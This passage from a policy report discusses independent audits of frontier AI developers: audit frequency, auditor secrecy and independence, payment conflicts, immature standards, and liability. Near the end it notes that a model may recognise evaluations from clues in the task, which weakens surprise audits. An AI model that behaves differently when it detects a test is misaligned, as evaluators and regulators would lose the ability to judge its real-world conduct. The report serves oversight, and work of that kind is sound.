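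The best interval also depends on the cost of an audit and the harm done by undetected faults. Under the square-root formula, auditing once a year at $1 million per audit is cheapest only if the deterioration rate multiplied by the yearly harm of an undetected fault is about $2 million. If a company developed one serious fault a year and each did harm at a rate of $100 million a year, the best interval would be about seven weeks, which is less time than a second-level audit takes. At that level of harm, the company needs continuous checks for some faults as well as occasional deep audits.

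### Secrecy and independence

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders constant access. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the company's safeguards. Competitors may also share an auditor, who could unintentionally pass ideas between them.

Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises, using monitored computers, and dividing sensitive information among team members. They can also run tests in a secure computing environment that hides the model from the auditors and the tests from the company. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

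Secrecy rules can also weaken an audit. An auditor who cannot copy a log may struggle to defend a finding the company disputes, and a second team cannot check work it has no right to see. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. This seems right because otherwise a company could improve its result by withholding the worst evidence.

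Even if nothing leaks, evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. California will bar auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. According to Mondaq, it will also bar individual auditors from auditing work for which they were materially responsible at the company in the previous 12 months. Rotating evaluators after some years, as the American nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors, would be another sensible safeguard.

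Payment is harder to fix. Illinois bans financial interests between developer and auditor, and it bans payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system. Brundage and colleagues recognised the problem and wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

### Too few auditors and no settled standards

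Many people who understand frontier AI well enough to audit it work for the developers or own shares in them. Excluding them all may leave too few auditors, but admitting them without restrictions makes the audits less credible. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, while other team members may hold shares if they disclose them. Recent employees could advise on narrow technical points without leading the audit.

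The small number of developers also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees may threaten the auditor's independence. If every client paid the same, an auditor would need at least ten clients to keep each at or below 10%, and seven for 15%. A firm that audited only the four companies in METR's spring exercise would get an average of a quarter of its income from each, so it would have to do other work or be paid from a common fund.

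Auditors also lack agreed tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. There is also little agreement about the main risks and how they might arise. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These are fairly clear for company finances but are still being worked out for the safety of AI agents.

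Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors and a public body that can inspect the auditors themselves, much as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. California's criteria for approved auditors may also help, since the state must consider existing standards and consult AI companies and safety experts. These measures will not produce many experienced auditors by January 2028.

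Audits can begin before the standards are complete, if auditors separate simple checks from difficult judgements. An engineer doesn't need a theory of how AI models form goals to test whether an environment is cut off from the internet. Auditors can also check whether the monitors are on, whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the right person approved a release. It is much harder to judge whether a model would misbehave in a situation nobody has tested, and auditors should report their uncertainty about this separately from the simpler findings.

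### False reassurance and liability

A clean audit could do harm if it led customers to trust a developer more than the evidence justified. California tries to limit this by requiring audit reports to describe the audit's limitations. The state must also publish a statement that its criteria for auditors are not an endorsement of any AI system. These safeguards are useful for people who read the report, but a company can still advertise itself as "independently audited" without mentioning that it has released newer models since the audit.

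A related fear is that a company could use an audit to escape responsibility. A March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). This would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier and less reason to be careful once certified.

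Under the final law, a company's audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq notes that the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. In the March example, a court might reasonably give the audit some weight if someone sued over an April failure of the company's controls. If October's model caused the harm, an audit of February's model should count for very little.

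Liability could also make audits less candid. A report that lists serious faults may help someone sue the company, so the company has a reason to prefer an auditor who finds few. One remedy is to give companies credit for correcting faults promptly, rather than for being audited, so that they benefit from an auditor who finds faults early.

The Illinois General Assembly set the penalty for skipping an audit at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is no more than the lowest estimated cost of a second-level audit, so a large developer that considered only the audit fee and the fine might save nothing by complying. Most will presumably comply anyway, because refusing a legally required audit would look terrible to customers and investors, but the fine adds little pressure to buy a thorough audit.

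### Which earlier evidence applies to AI developers

The Gujarat trial is probably the most useful evidence from another field, because AI auditors have the same motive to please the companies that choose and pay them. A developer's auditor could be chosen at random from an approved list and paid from a common fund. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests and checks of logs. We cannot infer from the trial how large the benefit would be for AI, where the right answer is often harder to establish than a pollution reading.

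The evidence on predictable schedules should also apply to the people who run AI companies. If auditors always come in March, managers may postpone a risky training run until April. A company can switch a monitor on moments before an announced audit, so auditors should check monitors without notice. They can inspect a year of training records by appointment if the company and its agents cannot alter them.

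Surprise audits help much less when a model recognises tests from clues in the task. To assess such a model, evaluators need samples of its behaviour in real use and tests that look more like ordinary work.

Deterioration rates from other fields should not be applied to AI. The nursing-home model implies that an inspection loses much of its value within six months, but a finding about an AI model can lose most of its value on the day the company replaces that model. The company often knows that date in advance, so auditors can plan around it. A company's safety culture may change more gradually, as a nursing home's does, but nobody has measured how fast.

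The best studies will also be hard to copy. OSHA could assign inspections by lottery among thousands of workplaces, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so one unusual company could determine the result. Researchers could still randomise the weeks in which auditors check each company, then use automated records to compare those weeks with the others. If monitors were off more often in weeks without a check, auditors would know that their visits made the company look safer than it usually was, much as satellite readings showed for air pollution.
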